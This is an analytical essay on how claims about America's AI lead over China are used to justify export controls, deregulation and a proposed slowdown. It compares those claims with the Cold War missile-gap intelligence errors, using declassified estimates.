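Reassuring accounts of China's aims also need checking. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he doesn't see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion, and he was careful to say "most". The head of Alibaba has named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal, so Webster's remark shouldn't be taken to mean that Chinese culture is too practical for such ambitions.

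## How gap claims are used to justify policy

Since 2022, American officials and companies have cited the gap with China in support of chip export controls, a crash programme to build AGI, lighter safety rules, looser copyright law and faster military use of AI. All these arguments depend on premise 4, that the policy will shift the gap in America's favour, and premise 5, that the policy's drawbacks will be smaller than those of losing the lead. Researchers have studied the effects of chip controls in some detail, with mixed results. Hardly anyone seems to have tried to measure how the other policies affect the gap.

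### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

The Biden administration imposed the October 2022 export controls because it believed that the United States was ahead and that China most needed advanced chips to catch up. A laboratory with fewer chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls raised the costs and uncertainty of developing AI in China. Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, designing models that needed less computing power and improving their software.

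Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told 36Kr in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company and that money had never been one. The founder of a successful Chinese laboratory has little reason to exaggerate how well American policy works, so his statement is decent evidence that the bans hurt.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that they have nevertheless done little to keep China behind. He notes that the best American model's lead on Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures exaggerate the change, because Arena percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point and the best models were nearing the maximum score on MMLU. On Epoch AI's index, China lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025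 and by about four to eight months in 2026.

After nearly four years of chip export controls, the gap had neither closed nor grown much. This could be because the controls had no effect, or because they kept China from catching up. Determining which is true would require knowing how Chinese laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that overcame the export controls. Abiri cites a training cost of $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he accepts that the full cost of development was probably much higher. But DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the United States tightened those rules a year later. DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the controls had loopholes, but it is weaker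 evidence of how a laboratory would manage under strict controls.

Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. A company that can no longer buy a part will spend more on research into making it, whether or not it succeeds. Because the study covers chip companies, it is also weak evidence about AI models.

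The controls probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, since computing power matters and China has less of it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months they added to the American lead. They also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could shorten the lead later.

### Selling chips to stay ahead

Anthropic wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. Nvidia has used the same lead to argue for selling chips to China. It called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", as Transformer reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, sided with Nvidia, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to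 our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Both sides think the lead matters, but they disagree about premise 4, partly over timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories make chips with 100 units of computing power this year and that American companies could sell China another 200 units every year. Suppose also that Chinese output doubles each year under export controls, because local customers have no other supplier, but grows by only 50% a year if American companies can sell freely.

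| Year | China's new computing power under controls | With American sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 350 |
| 3 | 400 | 425 |
| 4 | 800 | 538 |

In this example the controls work for three years and then backfire. Someone who expects AI to become decisive by 2028 should support them, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades might prefer to allow chip sales. Transformer makes a similar point about the Trump administration, several of whose officials doubt that AGI is near. If AGI is not the end point of the competition, there is much less reason to cut off China's supply of chips.

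The example assumes that a lack of customers holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they lack chipmaking machines instead, their output will grow at the same rate under either policy, and every American chip sold will add to China's supply. The second case seems closer to the truth at present. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, which suggests that Chinese customers wanted far more chips than their own industry could supply.

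Nvidia could reply that its sales keep Chinese programmers used to its software, which makes Huawei's chips harder to adopt. That may be true, but Chinese leaders want self-reliance whatever America sells. Anthropic's argument about the gap is stronger for the next two or three years, but it is unclear which company is right over ten years.

### Where chip policy stands in late 2026

The Trump administration has followed both sides' advice within a year. Trump and Huang arranged for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, and to ship it through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler,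 the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of these chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon says both companies have links to China's military. Each chip performs roughly one petaflop of the arithmetic that AI uses. Together, the approved chips would provide about 17 times the capacity that the city of Beijing aimed to add in the second half of 2026.

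Most of the AI chips the US approved for sale to China probably never arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

Policy changed again in November. Huang resigned amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips in foreign data centres. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) says the rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese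 customers from using the chips there remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November.

Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even those with approval. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed for older chips.

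The rule targets a real weakness, since Sullivan cited remote access and smuggling to explain why China's effective share of computing power is so much higher than its own production. But its timing had more to do with the scandal than with any new measurement of the gap. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Political Wire, described the rule as a sign of how the "Jensen Huang saga" was influencing the administration.

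### The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, put a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority. The commission claimed that China was also racing towards AGI. Its 2026 paper, *Two Loops*, describes China's AI effort as organised around open models and rapid deployment, which fits that claim poorly.

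Congress has not created the programme, so any effect on the gap is speculative. A single project could pool scarce chips and guard its secrets better than several companies do. It could also remove the competition that has pushed those companies forward, and give China a reason to start its own project. The recommendation came with no budget and no estimate of the risk of rushing to build AGI. The lack of a risk estimate is a serious omission, because the original Manhattan Project could test a bomb in a desert before using it, and an AGI project may have no equivalent test.

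### Deregulating to stay ahead

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers to report basic safety information. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said the release proved Trump right. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same to its own, which he thought it obviously would not.

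China had already gone further, requiring companies since 2023 to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that this delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Others have used China's strictness to argue against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia, warning senators against adopting rules like China's. Both a lack of rules in China and an abundance of them have thus been used to argue against American rules, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend much on how China regulates AI.

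The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and proposes fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. Some of this could plausibly affect the gap, since quicker permits for data centres would add computing power. But the plan would also delete references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety guidance, as Arbel and Tokson note, and it is hard to see how that would improve American models. The measured lag showed no clear trend in the first eight months of 2026, so there is no sign yet that the plan has lengthened the lead.

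SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Advertisements for the ban said "we can't let China get the upper hand", but the Senate removed the ban.

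Supporters of the ban had a reasonable point that a company may struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. The effect on the lead depends on whether the rules delay releases or slow research, and the slogans included no estimate of either. If a company must test each model for a month, it releases every model a month late but can work on the next one in the meantime, so a six-month lead in public releases would drop to five months and stay there. Rules that take up researchers' time eventually do more damage, because the loss accumulates. If they slowed American progress by 5 percent, they would shorten the lead by 0.6 months in a year and three months in five years.

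California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones showed no clear trend afterwards, which is weak evidence that the law did little to reduce the American lead.

Abiri calls the belief that safety rules slow a country down significantly the "low drag assumption", and says it is mostly false. Some of his examples are weaker than he thinks. He cites a British scheme that lets financial companies try out products under supervision. Firms that successfully completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better to begin with. He also cites the American drug regulator, whose typical review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it deadlines and more money. This is good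 evidence that well-funded regulators work faster, but a 9.9-month review of each new AI model would still take longer than most estimates of the American lead.

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are costly, but he is right that nobody has shown that all safety rules are. A requirement to publish a safety plan is very different from a ten-month review, so anyone who argues that "regulation will hand China the lead" should specify what kind of regulation they mean.

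### OpenAI's 2025 submission

When the White House asked the public for advice on preparing the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the reply, and China appears in each of the company's proposals.

OpenAI used a single claim about the gap to ask for several unrelated things: faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI, relief from state laws and freer use of copyrighted work for training. The request for data centres is the most closely connected to the gap, because computing power is America's clearest advantage.

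The argument about copyright is partly sound. A Chinese laboratory that trains on everything it can find would have an advantage over an American one that must leave out most books and newspapers. But American companies could also pay for them. Their models would then have the same data, and the dispute would be about whether AI companies or authors bear the cost. The rivalry with China can't settle that question, but it would become relevant if licences were so expensive or slow to negotiate that American models got noticeably worse. OpenAI could have tried to estimate whether that would happen.

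Other companies made similar requests. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, to protect national security and innovation. Anthropic, which now calls for slower development, urged officials to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

### Copied models

In 2026 Congress held hearings on Chinese laboratories copying American models, and American officials threatened to punish the practice. Unlike most claims about the gap, theirs includes a reason why the lead is small. If Chinese models are close behind mainly because they learn from American ones, stopping the copying would lengthen the lead.

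There is good evidence that copying happens. Besides the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported, Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and retold GPT-4's jokes. V3's behavior is ambiguous evidence, because the internet contains a lot of ChatGPT's text and a model could pick up these habits from it without anyone copying on purpose.

Evidence that copying happens doesn't show how many months copying takes off the gap. If it takes off one month, a successful crackdown would barely change the measurements, but if it takes off six, a crackdown would double the lead. Chinese laboratories could also switch to copying open-weight models, which account bans can't prevent. The warning in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind was a forecast of the combined effects of a crackdown and export controls, so it doesn't isolate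 the effect of copying either.

### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei used the American lead to support a very different policy, a slowdown in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he based his call partly on how very fast AI had been advancing since about that summer. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow.

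Amodei's plan would first give outside evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that employees have, including office space and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The leading companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from the American and other democratic governments. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China. He thinks a ban on uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, followed by shared tests before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

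In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. He still wants democracies to lead, but now says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". These positions are consistent, because a slowdown is not a pause and he now sees the risks as larger. A rough calculation can test his new claim, which is about premise 4.

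Suppose America is six months ahead and slows its progress by a quarter for one year while China continues as before. America makes nine months of progress at its earlier pace and China makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to three months. If half of China's progress comes from copying America, China also slows by an eighth, and the lead shrinks to 4.5 months. America would still be ahead in both cases, but whether losing 1.5 to three months is "relatively little" depends on how much each month matters. If China copied nothing, a two-year slowdown would eliminate the lead, which is presumably why Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and an agreement with China.

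The plan's opponents also cited the gap. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge, though Amodei had not proposed one. Leavy (2026) made a similar objection in a column headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

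*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that experts in China thought both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. They had a point about Amodei, who says openly that democracies should stay ahead. His American critics saw the same proposal as a gift to China because they were mostly thinking of the slowdown, whereas the Chinese experts were mostly thinking of the lead that the slowdown was meant to preserve.

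In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. The criticism is fair and applies at least as much to Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins".

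Little has come of the plan between governments so far. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and called major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such legislation anyway and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

### Who gains from the story

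*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) argues that the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to get the policies it wants. An account in Transformer, written by one of the four and drawing on the paper, describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him "America Must Win the AI War." Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

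In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the idea of an arms race wins American AI firms support from their own government and perhaps from others.

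The companies can reply that a speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, and Anthropic profits if its Chinese competitors have fewer of them. They disagree about whether these sales help or hurt the American lead, and their financial interests don't show which of them is right. Abiri's job at Peking University's law school is likewise no reason to dismiss his criticism.

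The charge does show that companies' warnings are weak evidence. You might think there is a 30 percent chance that a proposed rule would seriously harm the American lead, and then hear a company that would have to obey the rule warn that it would. If companies give this warning 95 percent of the time when it is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise only to 31 percent, because you would probably have heard the warning either way. A warning from someone who loses by giving it deserves more weight. Amodei's call for a slowdown may be partly of this kind, since Anthropic sells AI, though a company near the front could also benefit from a slowdown that binds everyone.

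Money also influences which arguments people hear. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund in 2025 that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority". No one spends a comparable amount to point out that a particular rule would shorten a six-month lead by two weeks. Policymakers who hear one side more often may overestimate how many experts hold its view. They can correct for this by asking for measurements and consulting people with no stake in the answer. Assuming the opposite of whatever the companies say would be a mistake.

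### The missing estimate of costs

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came close to stating premise 5 outright in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. He wrote that "Speed wins" and told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. His gap claim is about how quickly armies adopt AI, so comparing the two countries' best models cannot confirm it.

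Hegseth deserves some credit for naming both risks, since most gap arguments mention only one. But he estimated neither, and how they compare surely depends on what the AI is used for. A general instruction to prefer speed treats AI that schedules lorry repairs, where a mistake makes a lorry late, the same as AI that picks targets, where a mistake kills people.

Arbel and Tokson object that framing AI development as a race displaces the cost-benefit analysis governments apply to medicines, power stations and cars. They would weigh the value of an American lead in AI in the same way.

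Judging whether a safety rule is worth a shorter lead over China requires at least two estimates, one of how much the rule raises the chance of losing the lead and one of how much it lowers the chance of losing control of AI. Suppose the two outcomes would be equally bad, and each month of lead lowers the chance of losing it by one percentage point. A rule that shortens the lead by half a month then raises that chance by half a point, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of losing control of AI by more than half a point. Someone who thinks a month of lead is worth ten times as much would want the same rule to lower that chance by more than five points. These numbers would be guesses, but stating them would make it easier to see where people disagree.

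The cost of chip controls is the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia reports its sales. Abiri notes that the 2025 restrictions were expected to cost the company $8 billion in a single quarter. But the larger drawbacks are the hardest to measure, including faster growth in China's chip industry and worse relations with a government whose help a slowdown would require. For SB 1047, the Action Plan and the Pentagon strategy, officials and campaigners offered no comparable figure for what safety might be worth. Amodei also gives no figure for his claim that a slowdown could "greatly" improve safety.

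## The missile gap and whether AI repeats it

From about 1957 to 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. They used this "missile gap" to argue for bigger budgets, more weapons and a new president. The Soviet Union turned out to have had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961. Critics of the AI race often cite the episode as a warning. The American government has since declassified most of its estimates, so we can study how the mistake happened and whether people are repeating it with AI.

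### The bomber gap

The mistake began with estimates of Soviet aircraft. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. On 13 July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet bombers that could reach the United States. Air Force intelligence reasoned that the Soviets had probably built about twice as many as they showed. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

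Besides the air show, analysts had German wartime photographs, from which they knew the floor space of the Bison factory. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up as American aircraft workers had, and that a second factory would open. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to hit a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The factory calculation and the target calculation gave the same answer, which made people more confident in both than they should have been.

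A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor used tail numbers to find the flaw in the Air Force's estimate of Bison bomber production. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built in batches of five and was making half as many aircraft as the Air Force believed.

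The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If each batch had really contained ten aircraft, each Bison sighted would have had an even chance of a last digit from 5 to 9. The chance of seeing none of those digits would have been one in 16 after four sightings, but only about one in a thousand after ten. A fairly small number of photographs could therefore have settled the question.

In 1957 the estimators dropped their forecasts of a large Soviet bomber fleet, but they still believed the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at America. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

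### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower said the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air", and his popularity plummeted (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

In November a committee named after Rowan Gaither, who sat on RAND's board, gave Eisenhower a secret report on nuclear defence. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on how to detect an attack earlier and protect civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The report warned that a surprise attack could destroy much of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, on the ground. Newspapers soon obtained its conclusions. Kaplan notes that the committee's members could not have known that the missile forecasts had replaced a failed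 forecast about bombers.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, stated the worry more carefully in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1959. He argued that the number of American weapons that would survive a Soviet first strike mattered much more than which side had more missiles, because only the surviving weapons could deter a strike. This is a better argument than counting missiles, but the danger to American bombers still depended on how many missiles the Soviets had.

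### What the agencies predicted

The first big forecast, in late 1957, was that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it began a crash programme. Later forecasts differed by agency, and the table shows each agency's predictions for mid-1961 and mid-1963. Most of the figures come from the declassified estimates and from a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, *Closing the Missile Gap*.

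| Date of estimate | Agency | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | CIA and majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| February 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | CIA and majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
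| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | CIA and majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy figures for February 1960 are Kaplan's and count missiles, which could outnumber launchers.

The majority's February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's figure of 185 was within the majority's range, although people often blame the Air Force for the error. Only its forecasts for later years were much higher than everyone else's. The Army and Navy came closest, but their mid-1961 forecast was still about 12 times too high.

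The agencies' forecasts were off by hundreds of missiles, but their estimates of what the Soviet Union already had were off by only a handful. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, most of them agreed that the Soviet Union had started that year with "a few—say 10" missiles ready to fire.

The United States was never behind in ICBMs. Its first was ready in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty, and by late 1961 it had about 40, ten times as many as the Soviets. The declassified text of the CIA's September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, gives the Soviets 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts arrived at four only later, though some accounts attribute that figure to the estimate.

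### How the error arose

Until January 1960, the estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared it with the number the United States planned to build. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority". His successor, Thomas Gates, said a year later that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets would probably do. The new method was better, but it looked like a trick, and Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the "yardstick" had changed.

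Even the new method relied heavily on production capacity. In the February 1960 estimate, the low forecast assumed one working missile factory and the high forecast assumed two. Analysts also used American data when they lacked Soviet data. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), citing the historian Lawrence Freedman, explains that analysts predicted up to 500 missiles a year by extrapolating from the American economy. The Soviet economy was much weaker, and Soviet leaders thought about 200 ICBMs would be enough to deter an attack in the early 1960s.

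In about 1958, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few SS-6s, their first ICBM, and wait for a smaller missile. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts didn't know about the decision, so when they saw the SS-6 tests continue, they inferred that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959, but by August it had seen only 15. The panel correctly concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but it still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

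#### Missiles in places nobody had seen

American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force had a long list of places where missiles might be. In early 1960 a group from several agencies reviewed about 95 of them and confirmed one launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. According to the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a memoir by one of its analysts, this finding contradicted the standing estimate of 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. The Air Force said the other missiles existed but no one had found them.

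An example with invented numbers shows how good the disguises had to be for that explanation to hold. Suppose the Soviets had 200 launchers in 25 groups of eight, spread evenly over the likely areas, and the U-2s had photographed a fifth of those areas. If analysts recognised every group they photographed, the chance of missing all 25 would be 0.8^25, or about 0.4 percent, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against 200 launchers. If disguises were so good that analysts recognised only one in ten of the groups they photographed, the chance would be 0.98^25, or about 60 percent, and finding nothing would be very weak evidence.

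Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command took roughly this second view. They gave briefings on missiles they believed the Soviets had hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of ordinary barns could not disprove.

Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The missiles could have gone unseen on land that had not been photographed, but that could not easily explain the absence of so much activity. Army intelligence made a similar point in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, warning that rejecting negative evidence "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

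#### Budgets on both sides

A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would run most of it. In 1958, Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a likely presidential candidate, took him to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Dulles had the claim checked and found no evidence for it. The Soviets had fired six ICBMs, and Lanphier's sources may have counted shorter-range missiles too.

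Lanphier correctly objected that the figures were inconsistent. Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile ready, so six Soviet tests were too few to support a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the Soviets must have run more tests, while Dulles's staff slowly concluded that there would be fewer missiles.

The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, because money spent on Air Force missiles did not go to them. Kaplan reports that, partly for that reason, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low estimates seriously. Yet those estimates were the closest to the truth. The services' interests were a good reason to distrust all of their estimates, but did not show which one was most accurate.

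#### Bluff and secrecy

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and boasted that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. A CIA paper that June accepted the mass-production claim as fact. When his son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

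American secrecy then helped the error persist. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, since his staff had investigated the bomber gap and found that it rested on many assumptions. But much of his confidence came from the U-2, which he could not tell Congress about. Symington and his allies concluded that he was complacent or misinformed.

Even experts with security clearances saw only part of the evidence. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its estimates to contractors, so RAND's strategists got estimates from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions against attacks by only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious. They didn't know that some agencies predicted only 50.

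John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. He received briefings as a candidate, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular defence that nobody told Kennedy the truth. But the estimates he could have heard in those briefings were badly wrong. In August 1960 the CIA director himself forecast 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Kennedy's fault was to present a disputed forecast as settled and choose the figures that suited him.

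### How the gap closed

On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 sent to photograph targets that included suspected missile launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The United States then stopped its flights over the Soviet Union and lost its best source of photographs. Parkinson and Potter think the pictures from that flight would have identified both sites and might have raised doubts about the missile forecasts a year sooner.

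Satellites replaced the U-2 flights that August. The first successful mission of the CORONA programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground, so analysts could begin to rule out possible missile sites.

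Two other discoveries helped explain why there was so little to find. In October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people, including the head of the Soviet missile force. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a new type. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told them that Khrushchev's ICBM force was mostly a bluff.

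By June the majority had cut its forecasts sharply, but it still couldn't say whether the evidence was thin because its coverage was poor or because there were few missiles. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, so they could conclude that there were few missiles, though the Air Force still dissented. The September estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

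### What the United States built meanwhile

According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after Sputnik and created new grants for students. The Air Force dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air. The country eventually built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles.

It is hard to say how much of this the missile gap caused. The Atlas programme began before Sputnik, and Kennedy's and Johnson's officials settled the final number of Minuteman missiles years after they learned there was no gap. But the false estimates probably made the build-up faster and larger than it would have been. Some of the new weapons made a surprise attack less tempting, since a submarine at sea is much harder to destroy than a bomber on a runway. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile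 Gap Controversy* featured a conversation taped by Kennedy in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a harmful myth.

### Wohlstetter and Team B

The missile gap persuaded many people that American intelligence always exaggerates. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) attacked this belief. It compared what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972 with 51 newly declassified predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had made from 1962 on. It concluded that the United States had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments for a period that "dwarfs the three years or so" of the missile gap.

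He seems to have been right about ICBMs in the later 1960s. The Soviet Union went from 91 launchers in 1963 to about 1,500 in 1972, overtaking the United States in that period. But the 51 predictions are weaker evidence than they sound because they were not independent. Most were about the same build-up, and a single wrong belief, such as that the Soviets would stop once they had roughly caught up, could have made dozens of them wrong.

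Wohlstetter also argued that the missile gap was only an ICBM gap. He wrote that in the same years the Americans underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, and that the two errors roughly cancelled out. The 1960 and 1961 estimates partly support him. In August 1960 the agencies predicted 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1963. In September 1961 they expected 350 to 450 in 1962 or 1963, including a new intermediate-range type. If the later figure was right, the earlier one was 100 to 200 too low. The ICBM forecast of 400 was about 300 too high, so the medium-range underestimate would offset a third to two thirds of the ICBM overestimate.

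His explanation for the pattern, which he called "ethnocentrism", is more useful than the arithmetic. Americans had watched most closely for the missiles that threatened America, while the Soviets gave priority to Europe.

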